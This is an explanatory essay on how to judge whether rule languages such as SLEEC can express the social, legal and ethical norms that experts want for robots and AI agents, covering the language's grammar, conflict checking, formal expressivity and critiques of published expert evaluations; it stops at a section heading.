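# Testing whether a rule language can express the norms experts want: expressivity as a criterion for normative specification languages

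## What is a normative specification language, and when is it expressive enough?

A normative specification language is a formal or semi-formal language for writing rules about how a machine should behave. The rules state norms, which are standards for what an agent must, may or must not do. "Respect the user's privacy" is a norm, but it is too vague to test a robot against. "Do not film the user while they dress" is more specific. It becomes a normative requirement, concrete enough to check a system against, once someone ties "film" and "dress" to things a particular robot can do or detect. These languages are meant to let lawyers and ethicists write such requirements without becoming programmers, and to let software reason about the requirements.

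UNESCO, the OECD, the IEEE and others have published frameworks that call for AI systems to respect privacy, dignity and autonomy. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, point out that such documents give an engineer very little guidance on what a given robot should do at a given moment, and they set out a process for turning principles into rules. A team first lists what the agent can sense and do. It then picks the principles relevant to those abilities and finds an observable proxy for each one. For a home-care robot, the proxy for autonomy is the user's assent, which speech recognition can detect. The team then writes rules, such as one that stops the robot from phoning for emergency help for a few minutes after a fall if the user objects. Software checks the rules against one another, engineers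 build them into the agent, and final checks compare the agent with the rules.

Many of the people who write rules in these languages have no technical training. In *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), eight people wrote 233 rules for systems that the researchers had described to them. Only two were engineers; the others came from law, medicine, psychology, philosophy, ethics and safety analysis. Software then found 40 faults in the way the rules fitted together. A careful reader would probably miss many of these if the rules were in ordinary English, which is the main reason to write them formally. But writers then have to fit what they mean into a grammar that someone else designed. Expressivity is how far a language lets its intended users state the rules they want.

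### The SLEEC language

SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, and it is also the name of a small language for rules of these kinds. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, give its full grammar and meaning. They developed the syntax together with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who preferred it to an if-then-else style because rules with several exceptions were easier to read. (Tastes differ. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) keeps the core of the language but goes back to "if".)

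A SLEEC specification has two blocks. The first contains definitions, which list what the agent can perceive or do. An event happens at an instant, such as a user asking for help, a battery running low, or the robot sounding an alarm. A measure is a value the agent can read at any time. It may be true or false, a number, or a point on an ordered scale such as light, moderate, strong. Some measures come straight from a sensor, while others require inference, as when software estimates a person's distress from heart rate, face and tone of voice. Constants hold settings that can be left undecided until somebody installs the system.

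The second block holds the rules, and six words do nearly all the work in it.

- `when` introduces the trigger, which is always an event, optionally joined by `and` to a condition on measures.
- `then` introduces the response, an event that must occur.
- `within` sets a deadline. Without one, the formal meaning lets any amount of time pass before the response.
- `not` turns the response into a prohibition, and it needs a time limit, because a ban with no end would disable one of the agent's abilities for good.
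- `otherwise` supplies a fallback for a missed deadline. A firefighting drone that starts filming near a person must sound its alarm within two seconds, otherwise fly home; the loudspeaker might be broken.
- `unless` introduces a defeater, a circumstance that cancels the response or puts another in its place.

Defeaters can follow one another, each overriding what comes before it. The example below varies a recurring case in the SLEEC literature, in which someone asks a care robot to open the curtains.

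```
def_start
  event CurtainsRequested
  event CurtainsOpened
  event RobeOffered
  measure userUndressed: boolean
  measure userDistressed: scale(low, medium, high)
def_end

rule_start
  Curtains when CurtainsRequested
    then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds
    unless userUndressed
      then RobeOffered within 30 seconds
    unless userDistressed > medium
      then CurtainsOpened within 20 seconds
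rule_end
```

Suppose the user is dressed and calm when the request comes. Neither defeater applies, and the robot has a minute to open the curtains.

Now suppose the user is undressed and moderately distressed. The last defeater requires distress greater than "medium", so only the defeater about undress applies, and the robot must offer a robe within 30 seconds. The robot also may not open the curtains until it has offered the robe. This is not obvious from the English, but it follows from the formal meaning because both events belong to this rule and only the offer is required at this point. After the offer, the rule is complete and no longer stops the robot from opening the curtains, even if the user is still undressed.

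In the third situation the user is undressed and highly distressed, so both defeaters are true. The last one wins, and the curtains must open within 20 seconds. Whoever wrote this rule judged that refusing a person in that state would do more harm than exposing them. A reader who goes from top to bottom and stops at the first condition that holds will get this case wrong. The rule works from the bottom up:

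```
if userDistressed > medium   then open within 20 seconds
else if userUndressed        then offer a robe within 30 seconds
else                              open within 60 seconds
```

The robot reads both measures at the moment of the request, so if the user puts on a shirt ten seconds later, the robot must still provide a robe. A defeater may also have no response of its own, in which case the rule lapses when that defeater determines the outcome. Logicians have argued about how to read "unless". For instance, *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) finds that treating it as "or" leads to inconsistencies when a rule contains more than one "unless". SLEEC stipulates a reading with the ladder above.

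### What software does with the rules

Getir Yaman and colleagues automatically translate each rule into tock-CSP, a notation for processes that interact over time, in which an event called tock marks the passing of one time unit. The translated rule defines a set of permitted sequences of events, which a program called a model checker can search exhaustively to check the rule's properties.

Two rules are free of conflict if every sequence of events that both allow can be continued in a way that both allow and that includes at least one event other than a clock tick. Suppose an ethicist notices the gap in the curtain rule and adds another rule: when somebody requests the curtains and the user is undressed, do not open them within ten minutes. If the user is also highly distressed, the first rule requires the curtains to be opened within 20 seconds, and the new one forbids opening them for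 600. The checker would report the request, the readings for undress and distress, and twenty clock ticks, after which no such continuation exists. In the published drone example, the conflict depends on timing in a less obvious way. One rule sends the drone home within a minute of a critical battery warning if the air is cool, while another keeps it away from home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. In the counterexample, the alarm goes off 13 seconds after the battery warning, and 47 seconds later no move satisfies both rules.

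The same methods find redundant rules, which forbid only what another rule already forbids. They can also check a model of the agent against each rule. Getir Yaman and colleagues found a counterexample in which a simple drone design flew home one second after sounding its alarm. Such counterexamples are hard for a lawyer to follow, and *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes software that uses a language model to explain them.

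All of this works only on rules that somebody has managed to write down, so it matters whether the language is expressive enough. People who call a language expressive enough may mean that it has enough expressive power, that it has a form for every type of norm on some list, or that experts can encode in it the rules they have in mind. A language can do well on any one of these criteria and badly on another.

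### Expressive power

Logic and computer science define expressivity exactly. Language A is at least as expressive as language B if every statement of B has an equivalent in A. This doesn't depend on users' skill or patience, so a mathematician can settle the question without studying them.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to 17 ways of giving an AI agent its objective. In their set-up an objective ranks all the policies (ways of behaving) that are open to the agent in some environment. Write Ord_A(E) for the set of rankings that formalism A can produce in environment E. Then:

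A is at least as expressive as B if and only if, for every environment E, Ord_A(E) ⊇ Ord_B(E).

This ordering is partial because, in many pairs of the 17 formalisms, each can express an objective that the other cannot. Linear temporal logic, discussed below, has this relationship with several kinds of reward function. The definition also depends on what "equivalent" means. Subramani and colleagues compared whole rankings of policies rather than only the best policy, because training often fails to reach the best policy and the ranking of the others then matters. For rule languages, the natural choice is to call two rules equivalent when they allow exactly the same behaviour.

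Programming languages make trouble for this kind of comparison. Nearly all of them can compute everything that any computer can, so by the plain definition they come out equal, and yet programmers go on insisting that some are more expressive than others. Felleisen (1991), in *On the expressive power of programming languages*, found a way to make sense of the insistence. Take a language, and a larger one that adds some construct to it. The question is whether one can translate programs of the larger language into the smaller one while leaving everything else in them alone. Felleisen's definition sets these conditions on the translation:

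- It turns every program of the larger language into a program of the smaller one.
- It keeps each construct that the two languages share, and translates only the parts inside it.
- The translated program terminates exactly when the original does.

If such a translation exists, the smaller language can express the construct. A stricter version, macro-expressibility, also requires a fixed template for each added construct, with slots for the translated parts. A loop of the form "repeat *s* until *e*" meets this requirement because "*s*; while not *e* do *s*" can replace it wherever it occurs, so a programmer without it lacks only a convenience. When no such translation exists, doing without the construct means reorganising the whole program, and Felleisen calls the larger language more expressive.

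Felleisen's own example is a procedure that handles transactions and counts them. In a language with assignment (the power to change the value of a variable), the count takes a line or two inside the procedure. Without assignment, every place in the program that calls the procedure has to pass in the current count and take back a new one. Both programs do the same job, but in the second the counting code is spread throughout the program, and a reader has to go through all of it to confirm that it is counting. Felleisen conjectured that, in general, programs in less expressive languages fill up with repeated patterns that make up for missing constructs. He also proved a useful test. If two phrases are interchangeable in the small language and a new construct makes it possible to tell them apart, no template can express that construct in the small language. For example, calling a function once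 is equivalent to calling it twice and discarding the first result, unless assignment lets the function behave differently the second time. The notion remains in use; *Expressive Power of One-Shot Control Operators and Coroutines* (2025) restates it to compare newer constructs.

Felleisen's test is for programs, but it also applies to rules if "allows the same behaviour" replaces "terminates". *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* adds a scope to SLEEC, which is a tag that marks a rule as valid only in a given context, such as in a hospital or at night. A rule writer can get the same effect without a scope by declaring a measure for the place or time and adding it to the rule's condition. The change stays inside the rule, so the scope is a convenience.

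It is less clear whether defeaters add expressivity. One can split the curtain rule into three rules without any "unless", one for the default and one for each defeater, each with a condition that excludes the cases that would override it. A rule with *n* defeaters becomes *n* + 1 rules, which is tedious but leaves the rest of the rule set unchanged. The new rules are not quite equivalent to the original under the published semantics, because the rule about the robe no longer mentions the curtains, so the robot may now open them before it has offered anything.

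An override that applies across several rules is harder to express in SLEEC. Among the sample rules that Calinescu and colleagues give for a home-care robot, one requires a call to the emergency services when the smoke alarm sounds, and another forbids the call for a few minutes when a person on the floor does not assent to it. The two conflict if there is a fire. A rule author may well want to state once that smoke overrides any ban on calling for help. But a SLEEC defeater attaches to a single rule, so the author has to add "unless there is smoke" to every rule that bans the call, including any written later. As with the transaction counter, SLEEC can produce the behaviour, but only through edits throughout the rule set.

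### Lists of norm types

Researchers who formalise law tend to ask whether a language has a form for each kind of norm. They might list obligations, prohibitions, permissions, exceptions, deadlines and contrary-to-duty obligations (those that arise when somebody breaks another obligation), then mark each as present or absent.

An exchange about linear temporal logic (LTL) shows how much this can differ from expressive power. LTL is a standard language for stating how a system should behave over time, and its formulas describe sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, used a fictional privacy act to argue that LTL does not suit real norms. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but destroying illegally collected information before looking at it is a defence. The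 act also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Governatori translated prohibitions as "never happens" and permissions as "happens eventually", with a special operator for the defence. He then described an organisation that has no court order, collects personal and medical information at the same time, and later destroys the personal information unread. Collecting the medical information was illegal, yet all his formulas are true in this scenario.

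Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation was at fault and the logic was not. Being allowed to do something is very different from being about to do it. They wrote three ordinary LTL formulas that sort every possible course of events into fully compliant, compliant after making amends, and violating. The one for violations is short. With *C* for the court order, *A* for collecting personal information, *B* for destroying it, *D* for collecting medical information and F for "eventually", it reads:

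F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

The formula is true if, at some point, there is no court order and the organisation either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. The organisation in Governatori's story satisfies it, as it should.

Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL can separate lawful conduct from unlawful, at least in this example. But their formulas don't represent permission explicitly. The act makes one norm depend on a permission, while the formulas make it depend on the court order. This works because a court order is the only ground for permission that the act recognises. If the legislature added the patient's consent as another ground, all three formulas would need rewriting. Governatori had asked that a language for norms treat obligations and permissions alike as "first class citizens". The reply does not meet that requirement, so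 LTL still lacks an item on the list.

A list is also limited, because it records only the distinctions that theorists have found worth drawing. A language may have a form for every entry and still frustrate the person trying to use it.

### The rules that experts have in mind

Getir Yaman and colleagues framed expressivity as whether the language allows ethicists, lawyers, sociologists and psychologists to define the rules for an autonomous agent. Answering this takes tests with actual experts and actual systems, not a proof, and the result holds only for the rules those experts wanted. The result has two measures. Coverage is the share of the wanted rules that the experts, or somebody on their behalf, could encode. Fidelity is whether an encoded rule requires what its author meant, and high coverage is worth little without it.

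SLEEC has most of the expressive power that the curtain case needs, including the right norm types, but an expert cannot write the rule in the form in which they thought of it. In the English version that *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* quotes, a robot facing an undressed user must keep the curtains closed and tell the user why. This combines a prohibition with an obligation, and SLEEC has both, along with deadlines and exceptions. But a SLEEC response cannot join two events with "and", a limit that the experts in the 2025 evaluation ran into. The published SLEEC rule instead has a single event, a refusal. An expert who wants both parts can write two rules with the same trigger, one for the explanation and one for the ban, but must then choose how many minutes the ban lasts.

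SLEEC responses state what must or must not happen, and the grammar has no form for what an agent may do. Permission appears only by default, when a defeater switches a rule off. For example, the drone's camera rule lapses in great heat, which is a sign of fire, and the drone may then film bystanders. Anyone checking SLEEC against a list that includes explicit permission would have to mark it absent. The experts in the evaluation nevertheless reported that, overall, they could express their requirements. Perhaps they had no use for explicit permissions in a drone and a dressing robot, or perhaps they stopped looking for them after seeing the grammar. We cannot tell which from a trial that checks only whether people managed to write their rules.

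### Completeness, correctness and usability

When a rule that ought to exist is missing or does not work, the language is only one suspect.

The simplest explanation is that nobody thought of the rule. The curtain rule protects an undressed user but not an undressed visitor. The rule set is therefore incomplete, and it can be fixed by adding a new measure and another rule in the same language. Kolyakov and colleagues built software to check for this. The rule writer specifies a concern, meaning a behaviour that must not occur, and the software looks for a way it could occur even if every rule is obeyed. If it finds one, the rules are insufficient. The opposite fault is over-restrictiveness, where no agent could obey all the rules and still do its job. Both are faults in a particular set of rules, and they can occur even in a perfectly expressive language.

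Correctness concerns the tools. If the checker had failed to detect the conflict between the curtain rule and the ethicist's ten-minute ban, the language could still have expressed both rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues evaluate correctness, checking time and usability separately from expressivity.

Usability is the hardest to separate, and the evidence again comes from LTL, a small language that is powerful by most standards. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people who use LTL understand it, through three written surveys and a round of interviews over two years. The participants were students on an applied logic course (90 in the first round, 57 in the second, 11 in the interviews) and 29 researchers with some prior exposure to LTL, most of them in formal methods. They translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged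 whether given sequences of states satisfied a formula. In the interviews, they reasoned aloud. Researchers and students made similar errors, most often when translating English into LTL, which is the direction anyone writing a rule has to work in.

None of this counts against LTL's expressive power. "The light comes on after one or more steps" translates exactly as "next, eventually, light", whether or not a given student finds the translation. But expressive power is harder to separate from usability when the question is what experts can encode, because the answer depends partly on the experts. Kolyakov and colleagues found that experts working with an early version of their tool lost time to misspelt names and undeclared events, with no message to show where the problem was. An expert who gives up at that point has failed to encode a rule, but not because of the grammar.

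In their second survey, Greenman and colleagues sensibly let students answer that a sentence had no translation into LTL. That answer differs from a wrong formula, and someone fluent in LTL can check it by trying to translate the same sentence. If the fluent person succeeds, the obstacle was learning or tooling. If they also fail, or succeed only by changing what the rule requires, the language is the likely cause.

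## How did the SLEEC study test whether experts could encode their rules?

On expressivity, Getir Yaman and colleagues asked whether SLEEC would "support the specification of rules covering a wide range of SLEEC concerns". They explained this as whether experts can define an agent's rules in the language. A language could do well on one of these and badly on the other, because the first is about how varied the rules are and the second is about who can write them.

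Variety is the easier of the two to show. The article includes ten of the rules, labelled by type, and all five labels (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) appear at least once. But a label only shows what a rule is for. A five-minute ban has the same grammar whether it protects someone's privacy or respects a religious custom, so a wide range of labels does little to test what the language can express. The rest of the evidence concerns the experts.

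### The experts and their task

The researchers recruited five people. Their backgrounds were:

- psychology and ethics
- law and ethics
- ethics
- moral psychology and law
- engineering and goal modelling (drawing up a system's aims and the tasks that serve them)

None of the experts was a sociologist, although sociologists are among the language's intended users. The engineer presumably had some practice with semi-formal notation, which the others may not have had.

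The experts wrote rules for two systems. The first was a firefighting drone that looks for a fire at a warehouse with a thermal camera, sends video to a human operator, and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. The second was a robot that helps a physically impaired person who lives alone put on a gown or coat. It also watches for falls, can call a support operator, and controls the heating, lights and curtains. Both systems are adapted from designs in the research literature. The SLEEC developers had already used both to demonstrate an earlier version of their tool, so the study did not test the language on new systems.

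The experts could write rules for the systems as described, or for future versions with any further abilities they imagined. The researchers encouraged them to imagine such abilities because this would produce a wider range of rules and so a harder test. Each expert worked alone at first, and later they negotiated and collaborated in joint sessions.

Having the experts work alone first was a good choice because five people writing separately give five independent trials of the grammar. In a group, one person who finds a way around a difficulty can share it with the others. But the published counts combine both phases, so readers can't tell whether an expert struggled alone and then got help. Getir Yaman and colleagues also don't report how much training the experts had in SLEEC or how long they spent writing.

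### The counts and the verdict

| | Experts' rules | Researchers' rules | Total | Match the modelled system | Left after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 13 | 4 samples | 17 | 8 of the 17 | 9 |
| Dressing robot | 14 | 7 synthetic | 21 | 6 of the experts' 14 | 16 |

Only 27 of these 38 rules came from the experts. The four drone samples are worked examples that introduce the language earlier in the article. The researchers wrote the seven synthetic robot rules to cover further elements of SLEEC, which suggests that the experts' own rules left parts of the grammar unused. None of these 11 rules is evidence of expressivity, because a rule written to exercise an existing construct cannot show that a construct is missing.

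The sample rules in the 2025 article are easy to confuse with the experts' 13 rules. GSSI Robotics' *Firefighter Scenario*, a web page by researchers who reused the drone case in 2026, lists the four samples as "Elicited SLEEC Rules" and includes none of the experts' rules.

A rule matched the modelled system if the system had every event and measure in the rule. The counts for the two systems are not quite comparable, because the eight matching drone rules may include samples. All four samples are probably among the eight, since they use only names from the drone's definitions. In that case, the experts wrote ten rules about abilities the systems had and 17 about abilities the experts had imagined. One of the 17 has the drone spray water once it has confirmed a fire and the temperature is above 60 degrees. If a person is nearby and the water pressure is high, the drone must warn them and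 spray within 45 seconds.

The experts found the tool user-friendly and "were able to express their requirements", and the researchers describe the language as intuitive. They also report that the experts had to modify some rules because SLEEC requires a time limit on every ban, allows only one event in a response, and does not accept vague times such as "in a few minutes".

### What the consistency checks added

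The researchers then ran all 38 rules through their software, mainly to test it. For the drone, it reported eight conflicting pairs of rules and 22 redundant pairs. In a session of about two hours, the researchers showed the experts each pair and asked whether they understood the problem. Experts who understood it could propose deleting, changing or combining rules, or leaving them alone.

The experts agreed that every problem was real. Many pairs of rules were redundant because the drone could do so little that several people had written much the same rule. The group deleted five redundant rules and two conflicting ones, split another in two, and combined a couple more, which left nine. Only two of the nine matched the modelled drone.

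The robot's 21 rules had three conflicts and six redundancies. The conflicts came mostly from experts who had written the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities. After the repairs there were 16 rules. (The researchers list three deletions for conflicts and three for redundancies, which would leave 15, so perhaps one deletion solved a problem of each kind.)

The fall from 38 rules to 25 doesn't show that the language failed, because an expert might delete a rule that the language can express if a colleague has already written it. The 25 rules don't measure the language's success either, since Getir Yaman and colleagues don't say how many of them came from the experts.

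The checks establish that the rules were valid SLEEC, with a grammar and a formal meaning that software could process. They also provide a little evidence that the rules were faithful to what the experts meant, because an expert who agrees that a conflict is genuine has seen and accepted one consequence of a rule. This evidence covers only the rules that the software flagged and only the consequences that it displayed.

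The robot's rule about falls shows how much can get past the checks:

```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
  unless not assentToSupportCalls
  unless emergency
```

According to the researchers, the rule requires the robot to call for support after a fall, with the user's assent unless there is an emergency. But as printed, the whole rule lapses in an emergency because the last defeater has no response of its own, so the robot has no duty to call anyone.

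Adding `then SupportCalled within 1 minutes` to the last line would make the rule express the intended norm, so the error is one of fidelity, not a limit of SLEEC's grammar or expressive power. The rule passed the consistency checks without this addition, and the software then confirmed that the model of the robot complied with the flawed rule. Getir Yaman and colleagues don't say who wrote it, so the mistake may not be an expert's. A count of successfully encoded rules would include this rule regardless of who wrote it.

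Finally, the researchers checked models of the two agents against the rules that matched them, two for the drone and five for the robot. Each model broke one rule. The drone flew home on a critical battery without first checking whether anyone was nearby. The robot's one-minute deadline for calling support conflicted with a rule that allowed two minutes to resume an abandoned dressing attempt. A domain expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict. These findings are useful for the designs, but they don't show whether experts could write the rules, which were already in SLEEC by then. The other 18 rules were not checked because no model had the abilities they mention.

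### How much weight the verdict can bear

Calculating coverage requires a list of the rules the experts wanted, preferably from before they saw the grammar. Getir Yaman and colleagues report only the rules that the experts produced. They don't say how many of those the experts had modified, or whether the experts had abandoned any others. The published counts would be the same whether the experts wanted 27 rules and encoded them all, or wanted 40 and gave up on 13 that they couldn't fit into SLEEC.

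The missing list also makes fidelity hard to judge, because there is nothing to compare the encoded rules with. Some SLEEC researchers have since acknowledged a related problem. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) argue that working at the level of rules leaves the stakeholders' intent implicit. They instead begin by recording each goal's source, the principle behind it and a plain-language definition. For a network of body sensors, one definition is to restrict monitoring to the vital signs that the patient has authorised. Software then uses fixed templates to generate SLEEC rules from the record. A reader could compare the rules with this record, but the method would not show whether experts can encode their own norms, because the software does the encoding.

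It is also unclear who judged the 2025 evaluation a success. The judgement appears to rest on what the experts told the researchers, who report no questionnaire, scoring scheme or independent reader. The experts gave their opinions of the language to the people who had built it, which tends to make opinions more favourable. The experts' remarks also mix expressivity with usability, since "user-friendly" and "intuitive" describe how pleasant a tool is to work with.

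Getir Yaman and colleagues say that they recruited the five evaluators, but not whether any had worked on SLEEC before, so some may have helped to design the language. The five came from much the same disciplines as the experts who had worked on the syntax with the developers, and one of the article's six authors, Beverley Townsend, is at a law school.

If the evaluators were new to the language, the study is a small but real test of whether outsiders can use it. If they had helped choose its constructs, the study mostly shows that people can write rules in a notation made to suit them. By 2026, Calinescu and colleagues were describing the language as "co-defined and validated" with technical and non-technical stakeholders. That phrase omits that five people validated the language's expressivity, and that the same people may have helped define it.

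Getir Yaman and colleagues discuss several threats to the validity of their study. They accept that their assumptions about the two systems, or about the rules such systems need, may be wrong, but reply that the systems come from published research and that people with relevant expertise supplied the rules. They also accept that bias may have affected the results. In response, they point to the experts' different disciplines and the diversity of the rules, and they have put their models, rules and code online so that others can repeat the work. Mixed disciplines protect against the quirks of a single profession, but less against anything all five experts had in common, such as the same instructions from the same research team.

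The threat closest to the expressivity question is that SLEEC may be unable to express the rules other agents need. The researchers reply that experts from other disciplines gave constant input while they developed the language, and that the participants imagined extra abilities. The point about expert input is weak. That input probably made SLEEC a better language, but it can't replace a test on people who had no part in making it, and it adds to the worry about who the evaluators were. The researchers concede that they need more case studies in different domains, and they plan to involve more experts. They don't list the uncounted modifications as a threat.

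The study shows that a handful of experts could encode a fair number of rules in SLEEC and were satisfied. This matters because many formal languages would probably fail even that test with lawyers and ethicists. However, the study does not report what share of the experts' rules SLEEC can express, and the rule about falls is a reason not to assume that the encoded rules match what the experts meant.

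### 233 rules for nine systems

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes how eight people wrote a much larger collection of SLEEC rules, the 233 that Kolyakov and colleagues later used. Feng and colleagues count three of the eight as engineers, although Kolyakov and colleagues count only two. For each system, one or two technical people worked with one to four non-technical people. They wrote the rules together, then met to review and agree on them.

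| System | Rules | Defeaters | Writers (non-technical + technical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care robot | 39 | 8 | 2 + 2 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 39 | 4 + 1 |
| Health monitoring with body sensors | 29 | 4 | 2 + 2 |
| Monitor of drivers' attention | 28 | 3 | 2 + 1 |
| Emergency-department triage | 26 | 20 | 3 + 1 |
| Checker of data-processing agreements | 26 | 4 | 1 + 1 |
| Collaborative factory robot | 20 | 8 | 2 + 1 |
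| Self-driving car that gives way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 20 | 1 + 1 |
| Forest-protection drone | 15 | 5 | 2 + 2 |

These systems are far more varied than a drone and a dressing robot, so it seems unlikely that SLEEC suits only the two examples it was developed with. The dressing robot is also unusual. It has 39 defeaters in 31 rules, while the six systems with the fewest defeaters have a total of 32 in 157 rules. A study that relies on the dressing robot will test exceptions thoroughly, but it may miss whatever is difficult about the other systems.

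As evidence of expressivity, the collection has some of the same gaps as the 2025 study. Feng and colleagues wanted to know how well their software finds faults in a set of rules, so they had no reason to record norms that the writers failed to encode. Every team included at least one technical person, so the 233 rules don't show what a lawyer or an ethicist can do unaided. All eight writers were also co-authors of the paper, which Feng and colleagues recognise as a threat to validity. To address it, they kept the co-authors who wrote rules apart from those who developed the software throughout the project. That stops the developers from tailoring the rules to their software, but the writers still had a stake in the paper.

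The most relevant evidence comes from the repairs, especially those made where the rules still allowed behaviour the writers had listed as a concern. For example, one concern was that the forest drone might delete pictures without telling its keeper within five minutes. The existing rules allowed this, so the writers proposed a new event for logging the drone's actions and two new rules, one requiring the drone to inform the keeper and one requiring a log entry.

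This comes closer to a test of expressivity, because the writers first stated what they wanted to prevent and then tried to write a rule that prevented it. They usually succeeded. Across the nine systems, 60% of the repairs added a rule and 23% refined one. The writers set aside only one problem as too complex, in the system that monitors drivers' attention. But they had to state their concerns in much the same notation as the rules, so the test would have missed any concern that the notation could not express.

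A public repository at the University of Toronto holds rule sets from this line of work in both plain language and SLEEC, with one version from before a round of validation and one from after. The repository is more useful than the 2025 article for studying fidelity because outsiders can compare what people asked for with what they encoded.

The forest drone's page, University of Toronto's *ASPEN (Autonomous Systems for Forest Protection)*, also shows that the number of rules depends on how they are counted. Feng and colleagues count 15 rules for this drone. The page lists 24, numbered R1 to R15, because several numbers cover more than one rule. For example, R7, R7_1 and R7_2 all deal with territory. One requirement often needs two or three SLEEC rules, so anyone who reports coverage has to say whether they are counting requirements or rules.

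One of the 24 rules requires `EnsureCompliance` to happen when somebody implements the system. A comment in the file explains that this event is about not contradicting existing legal protections. SLEEC accepts the rule, but nearly all of the rule's content is in the event's name, and it doesn't specify which protections apply or what the drone should do about them. Anyone can encode any norm this way, so a count of encoded rules overstates what a language can express unless someone also checks that the events have definite meanings.

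### Interviews about finished rules

A more recent evaluation sounds similar to the 2025 one but tests something else. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes interviews with four experts about the rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. The robot helps patients with diabetes follow their diet and exercise programmes. The researchers drafted the rules themselves, then two of the team interviewed each expert separately. They revised the rules as the interviews went on and ended with nine rules.

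All four experts worked in areas related to computer science and had published research on SLEEC. The researchers chose them by convenience sampling, meaning they picked people who were easy to reach. For each rule, they asked the experts whether it was correct and would help prevent unethical behaviour, whether it had the right ethical principles attached, and whether its label (social, legal and so on) was right. At the end, they asked whether any rules were missing.

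The experts mostly approved, but they asked for clearer wording in places, and one exception changed substantially. The original dealt with a patient's physical discomfort at the start of a training session. In the new version, if a patient wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm, the robot asks what they would prefer.

The experts disagreed more about principles. One rule lets the robot share a patient's data on request, except when the patient has not consented or the person asking has no authority. Two experts thought this exception protected the patient's autonomy, while the third saw it as simply a legal requirement. The researchers went with the legal reading. All three agreed about what the rule makes the robot do but disagreed about why it should, which is a question about ethics rather than the rule language.

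An expert's approval of a finished rule shows that the rule is readable and sensible, but not that the expert could have written it or that the language can state every rule the expert wants. Nobody asked the experts about either. The question about missing rules came closest, and it led one expert to propose a rule for patients who complain during exercise. The researchers managed to add the rule, but they were using a modified syntax that lets a response combine several actions, so this success does not carry over directly to the language that the 2025 experts used.

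The researchers published the transcripts of all four interviews and the successive versions of the rules, so a reader can trace what changed between versions and what the experts had said about it. In this respect the interviews are better documented than the 2025 study.

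## Can a rule about a capability that does not exist yet test a language?

About 17 of the 27 rules that experts wrote for Getir Yaman and colleagues relied on abilities that the modelled drone and dressing robot lacked. If such rules are a poor test of a language, only about 10 rules remain as evidence.

### Why ask experts to imagine

The drone's printed definitions contain only four events. Two happen to the drone (its battery runs low, or an operator starts the camera), and the other two are actions it can take, sounding the alarm and flying home. An expert who keeps to these definitions can write rules about when the drone should take either action, and little else, which helps explain why several experts wrote much the same rule. Such near-copies test the grammar hardly better than a single rule would.

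Researchers also tend to return to the same few systems. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) works through the example of a dressing robot, and *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) uses another in its tutorial. Imagining new capabilities is an easy way to get variety out of a familiar example. It also suits a rule language, which ought to outlast any particular robot.

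The figure of 17 probably overstates how much the experts imagined, because the researchers sorted the drone's rules by comparing them with a formal model that leaves things out. The drone's description includes a water sprayer, but a rule about spraying counts as a mismatch. Another mismatched rule, which requires the drone to test its efficiency within 24 hours of a full charge, takes little imagination.

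### Any ability can have a name

The main objection is that SLEEC makes imagined abilities too easy to encode. It runs as follows:

1. Declaring a new ability takes one line, such as `event GriefComforted` or `measure userLonely: boolean`.
2. The software does not check whether any sensor or motor stands behind that line. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, describe the names as "uninterpreted constants that do not carry semantics".
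3. An expert can therefore declare whatever they imagine and put it into a form that SLEEC already has.
4. The attempt could not have failed, so its success says nothing about the grammar.

It is easy to make this exact. Take any valid rule *r*, and let σ replace its names with new ones, keeping different names different and each measure's type the same. Then σ(*r*) is also a valid rule. If B(*r*) is the set of behaviours that *r* permits,

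B(σ(*r*)) = σ(B(*r*)).

The renamed rule permits the same behaviour under new labels. So if SLEEC can express the curtain rule, it can express any rule that differs only in its names, including one about a capability that does not exist yet, such as telepathy.

This matters more because many of the names, like the forest drone's `EnsureCompliance`, stand for broad goals. On University of Toronto's *CSI Cobot (Confident Safety Integration for Collaborative Robots)* page, the rules for a factory robot require `PrioritizeHumans` and `AssignLiability` whenever somebody prepares the robot for work. The ethicist was presumably there to work out how to prioritise humans. The home-care robot on University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* page must `ConsiderUserPractices` when it makes a suggestion. The page also lists a concern about cultural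 sensitivity, that the robot might make a suggestion and not `ConsiderUserPractices`. The software can confirm that the rule prevents this, but the check shows only that the rule and the concern use the same name.

Inventing names is also normal in SLEEC. Feng and colleagues counted 314 events and 219 measures accompanying the 233 rules for nine systems, and each system has more events than rules.

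### What it takes to ground a name

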